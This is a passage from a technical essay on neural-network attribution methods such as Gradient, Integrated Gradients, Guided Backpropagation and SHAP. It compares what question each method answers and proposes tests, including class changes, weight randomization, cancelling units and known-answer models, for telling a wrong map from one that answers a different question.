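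Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after that change. For $\ell$ to qualify, its average must be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood, apart from a constant if $\ell$ compares slopes. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in what the linear model has to match:

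| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added noise, in the limit of zero size | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Added noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The same, in the limit of factors close to 1 | Slopes |
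| LIME, KernelSHAP | Setting various groups of features to zero | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Setting one feature at a time to zero | Changes in output |

In the earlier example, the score equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. Close to $x = 2$, the best linear fit has a slope of 0, which is the gradient. Integrated Gradients uses the path of inputs $2\xi$, with $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The score's slope with respect to $\xi$ is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and the best constant fit to these slopes is their average, 1. The two methods therefore return 0 and 1 for the same feature, and each value is the best fit for its own neighbourhood.

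Even the best value, 1, differs from the true slope by 1 at almost every point of the path. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if an explanation fits the network well in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the closest simple model. In the example, the gradient is exact near 2, but someone who used it to predict the effect of lowering the feature to 0 would expect no change, when the score drops by 1.

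Han and colleagues tested the framework on records of life expectancy in different countries and on applications for home equity loans. In a neural network trained on the first dataset, methods based on setting or scaling features to zero, such as Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, were best at identifying features that hardly mattered when replaced with zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad were best when the researchers added noise instead. This strongly supports the view that disagreement reflects differences in what the methods measure, because Han and colleagues predict which method will do best from what it measures.

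Their own rule for choosing between methods is less convincing. When the network is linear, they require a method to recover it exactly, which they call a "sanity check". For continuous inputs, the gradient passes because it returns the weights $w$. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients return $w \odot x$, and they fail only because the rule tests for sensitivities rather than contributions.

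A clear question can also be too narrow to be useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the question a gradient answers, about the difference between an input and an infinitesimally changed copy, as "oddly artificial". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation gives no tangible information about a complex decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. That claim is too strong if it means that the gradient gives no information at all, since it gives the exact slope at one point. But that slope doesn't determine what the network does even a short distance away, so a map can be correct and sensitive to the model without being informative.

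### A question that Guided Backpropagation answers

Han and colleagues exclude Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and LRP from their framework for two reasons. They regard the first two methods as independent of the model, citing Nie and colleagues. They also point out that methods with modified backward rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

Exclusion alone doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Han and colleagues also exclude DeepLIFT, which passed Sixt and colleagues' tests, and list Grad-CAM as model-independent even though its maps change when the weights are randomized. They exclude LRP as a family, although its basic rule in ReLU networks without biases is the same as gradient times input, which is one of their eight methods. The first reason is also too strong for Guided Backpropagation, because that method depends heavily on the early layers.

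The second reason is sound, and a small example shows that no choice of neighbourhood can bring Guided Backpropagation into the framework. Here are two networks for pictures of two pixels, whose values are never negative:

$$f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Both networks compute $x_1$ for every such picture, so the second pixel never affects the output. Any fit to the function must therefore give the same result for both. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for both. Guided Backpropagation gives $(1, 0)$ for the first network but $(1, 1)$ for the second, because it discards the negative signal to the unit that cancels the second pixel. The map $(1, 1)$ is wrong as a description of how the output depends on the pixels.

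However, it is the exact gradient of the second network without the cancelling unit. Deleting that unit leaves $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, whose gradient is $(1, 1)$. In any network with one hidden layer, Guided Backpropagation returns the gradient of the same network without the units that lower the class score. The same is true in deeper networks if we start from the top, remove every unit that receives a negative signal from the units still present above it, and keep the pattern of active units fixed.

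The restated question is how the score would respond to each pixel if every unit that counts against the class were missing. Nie and colleagues' theorem shows that in a wide random network with one convolutional layer, the correct answer is nearly the same picture for every class. The argument from insensitivity doesn't apply here because its second premise, that the correct answers differ, is false.

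This is the best case I can make for Guided Backpropagation as a correct method, and it shows why "it answers a different question" is a weak defence on its own.

 Every procedure answers some question correctly, if only the question of what that procedure returns. The conditions above separate the restatements better:

| Question | Stated before the result? | Checkable without the method? | Use |
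|---|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to a small change in each pixel? | Yes | Yes, by changing pixels | Predicting the effect of small changes |
| Where are the shadows in this ultrasound image? | Yes | Yes, by looking at the image | Finding shadows |
| Which parts of the picture do the early layers respond to? | Not for a map sold as the reason for a class | Yes, by recording the units | Finding what the later layers had to work with |
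| How would the score respond without the opposing units? | No | Yes, by removing the units | None that is obvious |

Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement between methods is informative only when the methods share a value function (the output they measure for each set of features), a baseline, a path and a distribution of changes to the input. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and we have no reason to expect them to agree. This is a fair rule for the eight methods in Han and colleagues' framework, because we can say what each of them computes. But Guided Backpropagation computes a quantity for a different network, one without the opposing units, so it still gives a wrong answer to a user who wants to know about the original network.

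The rule also doesn't cover the argument from insensitivity, which compares a method with itself. Sarpong and Commey accept comparisons of this kind, since they call Integrated Gradients unstable if it ranks the features differently on two runs with the same settings. The argument from insensitivity instead faults the z+ rule because its answer doesn't change between two classes when it should.

### What pluralists about explanation can say

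Pluralists hold that one event can have several good explanations, suited to different purposes. Some go further and judge an explanation by what its audience makes of it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) contrasts this view with the demand that explanations be faithful to the model, and points out that people may find a faithful explanation opaque or arbitrary, which is a fair complaint about speckled gradient maps. But the same paper warns of friendly explanations that are "weakly tethered" to what the model did, and a map that looks like a clean drawing of a bird can easily be one of these. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) takes the view to its extreme by asking why, if the only aim is to make more oncologists trust a system's predictions, they should not be given a hypnotizing explanation.

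Most pluralists don't need to accept this. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) gives the example of a rainbow, which one person might explain by the laws of optics and another by the path of sunlight through raindrops. Both explanations are good, but both would be wrong if there were no raindrops.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) offers a more useful version of pluralism. It distinguishes explanations that expose a model's mechanism, make an output understandable, support general expectations about the model, or justify its use in society. An explanation's truth is separate from whether it helps people understand, but it should still identify causes that make a difference to the contrast someone has asked about.

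Pluralists have a good reply, which is that a map can fail to explain one contrast and still explain another. Suppose a map marks the cat in a photograph for both "Persian cat" and "spaniel". The map doesn't explain why the network chose "Persian cat" rather than "spaniel", but it may correctly explain why both scores are higher for this photograph than for a blank one. A user can check this by hiding the cat and seeing whether both scores fall. The reply works only if whoever presents the map states the contrast, because a caption that names a single class suggests that the map explains why the network chose that class over others.

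The strongest reply is that good explanations often contain falsehoods. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* compares explanation methods to idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. On this view, discarding negative signals might be one such simplification, and an error in the map wouldn't by itself be a reason to reject the map.

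Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealization can be valuable and asks when it succeeds. She applies a standard from the philosophy of science: a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they didn't interact, which is harmless at low pressure and high temperature because the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much farther. This simplification saved computing time but overstated farms' share of the pollution.

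A Guided Backpropagation map can be right or wrong, depending on the network and what the user wants to know. In a network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, there are no negative signals to discard, so the map is the true gradient. In a classifier with many classes, negative signals help determine which class gets the highest score, and discarding them credits pixels for contributions that other units cancelled. The omission may be harmless for a user who only wants to know what the early layers detected, but only if the discarded signals can be shown not to affect that answer.

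## Tests that separate a wrong map from an answer to another question

Five tests, used together, give strong but not conclusive evidence of whether a map is wrong or answers another question. Before running them, the user should write down the question, the output to explain and whether the signs of the scores matter, because a user who chooses the question afterwards can justify almost any map. Computing every map twice also helps. If two maps for the same model, image and class differ as much as the maps for two classes do, the difference between the classes is only noise.

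### Another class of the same model

The easiest test keeps the model and the image and changes only the class. The user finds two classes whose scores respond differently to the same change in the image, and confirms this by making the change. For instance, hiding a dog might lower the score for "spaniel" and leave the score for "Persian cat" unchanged. A method that marks the dog equally strongly for both classes is then wrong about at least one of them.

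If a method fails this test by producing nearly the same map for both classes, the map can't explain why the network preferred one class to the other, though it may still show what raises both scores. The test wrongly fails a method when the correct maps are alike, as they can be when both classes depend on the only object in the picture.

A stricter version of the test also computes a map for the difference between the two class scores. Wang and colleagues list linearity among the properties that designers commonly require. It means that if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. The gradient and Integrated Gradients have this property, but Guided Backpropagation does not. In the earlier network with four filters and two classes with opposite output weights, it gives both classes the map $(1, 1)$, so subtracting one map from the other gives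 $(0, 0)$. Applying the method directly to the difference between the scores doubles the output weights and gives $(2, 2)$. At most one of these results can describe how the pixels affect the difference, and the user can notice the conflict without outside information.

### Random weights and a changed function

Changing a network's weights doesn't always change the function it computes. If an experimenter swaps two hidden units together with all their connections, many weights change places but every output stays the same, and the saliency map should stay the same too.

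The experimenter should randomize only the last layer and measure how the class score responds to changes in the same few image patches before and after the randomization. If the responses differ, a correct map must differ too, so a map that stays the same is ruled out as an explanation of the class score. If a map stays the same when a middle layer is randomized, that may only mean that a skip connection preserved the function by bypassing that layer.

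How the experimenter draws the random weights also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) drew them with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, these random language models resembled the trained ones more than the networks with their original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. A saliency map could also change because the size of the weights changed, even if it doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

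### Untrained networks and edge detectors

Two controls show how much of a map's appeal doesn't depend on what the network learned. The user runs the attribution method on an untrained network and an edge detector on the image, then puts both results through the same test used to support the map, such as an occlusion test. Any smoothing or squaring applied to the method's maps should also be applied to the controls.

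If controls such as an edge detector do as well as the map, the comparison gives no evidence that the map shows what the network learned. The map could still be correct, since an exact gradient can follow edges, and trained and untrained networks can both respond to the only digit in an image. A map can also beat the controls without showing what the network learned, because an edge detector's rank depends heavily on how the experimenter removes pixels.

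### Features that can't affect the output

A feature that can't affect the output should get a score of zero. Wang and colleagues count this as half of an axiom called sensitivity; the other half is that a feature whose modification changes the prediction should get a nonzero score. To test the first half, the user can black out one corner of every image before it enters the network. An edge detector given the original image will still mark the corner. But this test is too easy for most attribution methods, because they multiply by the mask's zeros during backpropagation.

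A harder version lets two identical units read the corner and connects them to the class score with weights of 1 and −1. The units cancel, so the output still can't respond to the corner. In miniature, with pixel values that are never negative:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $(1, 1)$, the gradient and the Integrated Gradients map from a baseline of zero are both $(1, 0)$. Guided Backpropagation returns $(1, 1)$, as in the earlier example with a cancelling unit, and the z+ rule returns $(0.5, 0.5)$. These last two methods credit the second pixel, which has no effect. The example proves that the error can occur, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a trained classifier, where opposing units rarely cancel exactly.

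The test needs a feature that the model can't respond to at any input. If the model's output does depend on the feature but has levelled off at the input being explained, a contribution map is right to give the feature credit. Conditional SHAP, a respectable method based on Shapley values, fails this test. It fills in missing features with the values they tend to have given the known ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier examples in which it gives large scores to irrelevant features. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, with an average of zero. At $(1, 1)$, learning either feature is enough to know the output, so each gets 0.5. These scores correctly measure how informative each feature is about the output, but they are wrong as a measure of what the model uses.

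### Models with known answers

A procedure that returned the gradient with every sign reversed would pass all the tests above that can show an error. The mistake can be detected only by running the procedure on a model whose correct answer is known. For $3x_1 + x_2$, the correct slopes are $(3, 1)$, but the procedure would return $(-3, -1)$.

The test can also use a larger model. Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The experimenter plants a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that appears only in one class, verifies that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks the word near the top. The verification is essential because the model may have learned a different solution. If someone else trained the model, the experimenter can still answer a narrow question by changing one feature many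 times and recording the output.

These tests give misleading results when the planted problem is easier than the real one. Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, but the network could have filtered out the other object in its early layers. Sarpong and Commey also caution that the planted shortcut must match the fault the user is looking for.

A known-answer test requires knowing exactly which question the map answers, since $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 5)$ are both correct answers to different questions about the linear model at $(1, 5)$. The test with unused features only requires knowing that the question is about what affects the output. Changing the class or the weights works for any question whose correct answer changes with them. The comparison with untrained networks and edge detectors doesn't require knowing the question, but it can't show that a map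 is wrong.

### One network with two input encodings

A disputed test shows what happens when the question isn't precise enough. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If $m$ is the shift added to every image, here −1 at every pixel, the second network differs only in the biases of its first layer:

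$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m.$$

The new bias cancels the shift, so both networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients for the same digit. Kindermans and colleagues require a saliency method to return the same map for both, a property they call input invariance.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation met the requirement, but gradient times input and the basic LRP rule did not. Integrated Gradients met it with a black baseline but not with a zero baseline.

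The linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ equals 8 at the input $(1, 5)$. Shifting the input by −1 gives $(0, 4)$, where the second model, $3x_1 + x_2 + 4$, also equals 8. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(3, 5)$ for the first model and $(0, 4)$ for the second. But $(0, 0)$ in the second encoding corresponds to $(1, 1)$ in the first, and Integrated Gradients on the first model from a baseline of $(1, 1)$ also gives $(0, 4)$. Both maps are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. On MNIST, a baseline of zero is a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other.

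So the map changed because the reference point changed, which is not an error in Integrated Gradients. Labeling the map "compared with a black image" would be an error, because zero now means white. Users can avoid this by choosing the baseline as a picture, such as a black image, and shifting it along with the input, which leaves $x - \bar{x}$ unchanged. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its user would have to undo the shift first.

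Kindermans and colleagues also calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps for a digit, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in maps from gradient times input, the basic LRP rule and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. In the first network's encoding, a baseline of zero had become the image $-m$, which contains the cat's pattern in reverse. The maps were therefore based on a comparison that nobody would knowingly choose. A user who saw only the maps couldn't have known this, which is a good reason to publish the baseline with the map.

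Passing the input-shift test is little evidence in a method's favour, because Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution both pass despite being insensitive to the later layers. Guided Backpropagation passes because the two networks have the same weights, and PatternAttribution passes because it relies on covariances, which a constant shift doesn't affect. Kindermans and colleagues add that the gradient, like Guided Backpropagation, would differ between networks with different weights but identical predictions. This is wrong for the gradient, since two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes wherever the slopes exist.

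### Results for six procedures

In the table below, M marks a measured result, and I marks one inferred from a formula or a small example. The third column concerns occlusion tests. "Noise" means new random numbers for every map.

| Procedure | Another class | Random last layer | Compared with an edge detector | Unused features | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails (M) | Fails on VGG-16 (M) | Mixed (M) | Fails (I) | Finds the known object (M), wrong slopes (I) |
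| z+ rule | Fails (M) | Fails (M) | No result | Fails (I) | Wrong contributions (I) |
| Gradient | Passes (M) | Passes (M) | Mixed (M) | Passes (I) | Right slopes (I) |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes (I) | Passes with signs (M) | Mixed (M) | Passes (I) | Right contributions on a linear model (I) |
| Edge detector | Fails (I) | Fails (I) | Is the control | Fails (I) | Wrong unless the answer is edges (I) |
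| Noise | Passes unless computed twice (I) | Passes unless computed twice (I) | Mixed (M) | Fails (I) | Wrong (I) |

The comparison with an edge detector hardly separates the procedures, since even a random order of pixels beat the detector in the retraining test. The column on unused features separates them best, with the gradient and Integrated Gradients in one group and all the others in another, but it has no measurements. Adding a cancelling pair of units to a trained classifier would be a simple way to get some.

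For now, the measured case against Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule rests on the first two columns.

### Correct maps that mislead

Integrated Gradients does well in the table, but a loan applicant who took a positive score as advice to raise that feature could still be misled. Suppose a one-feature model's output falls from 0 to −0.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises back to 0 as the feature reaches 1. The output is rising at 1, but with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 0$. The negated model, $-f$, is falling at 1 and also gets a score of 0, as does a constant model. All three maps are correct as contributions, but none shows how a small change in the feature would affect the output.

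Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider a user who wants to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling, from the feature's score alone. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts "rising", and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it, each for the least favourable model. For every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and every rule for reading the scores,

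$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing. "Linear" here means that if the features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models, such as ReLU networks, flexible enough to behave differently outside it. As in the one-feature example, the proof uses the fact that changing a model away from the input can produce any score, whatever the model does near the input.

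The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. The result therefore supports choosing a method to fit the question, and doesn't show that attribution is hopeless.

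A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. That condition isn't sufficient, because for $n = 2$ and a fixed baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The claim does hold if the baseline values also average zero.

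Their experiments are more persuasive for tabular data than for images. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then found the true answers by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance almost everywhere, both at deciding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the output depends on it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Numerical error could explain part of the image result, because changing a single pixel may hardly affect a classifier's output, and with smaller changes the computed output sometimes didn't change at all.

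Querying the model directly avoids the problem but can take many evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five evaluations are enough for one feature.

### What reviews and checklists require

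Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist has ten items. One is to report the result of at least one randomization test, on weights or labels, and another is to report a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. They call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, and advise against relying only on a method that is largely insensitive to the parameters to support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

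This requirement is sound but too loose to catch the most important failures. A study could satisfy it by randomizing the whole network, which changes even Guided Backpropagation's maps. The checklist doesn't require a map of a second class or confirmation that the function changed. Its other items are more useful here because they require authors to report the output explained, the baseline, and whether they removed signs or rescaled the map before showing it.

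Dembinsky and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye. A map can look right because the model and the method are both sound or because both are flawed, and it can look wrong because only one of them, either the model or the method, is flawed. By their count, a person who judges by plausibility reaches the correct conclusion in only one of these four cases. They therefore want researchers to evaluate faithfulness to the model separately from how well people understand the explanation. Known-answer tests test faithfulness directly, because the experimenter already knows what the model does.

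### Random weights and sparse autoencoders

The random-weights control is also useful for methods that don't produce saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a larger network's activations with only a few of its many units, called latents, active at a time. Researchers use a language model to label each latent based on the texts that activate it, then score the label by how well it predicts where the latent is active.

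Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also ran a control in which each token, or word fragment, got a new random input vector every time it appeared. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest model.

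High scores therefore don't show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. For example, if a latent in a random network responds to one word, a label that names the word is correct, but it describes structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and they cite work on chess models in which training made a considerable difference.

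They found a difference between trained and random models with a more specific measure, the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. The entropy is zero if a latent responds to a single token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while latents in random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. Entropy alone can't measure quality, though, because it was consistently high in the control with random inputs.
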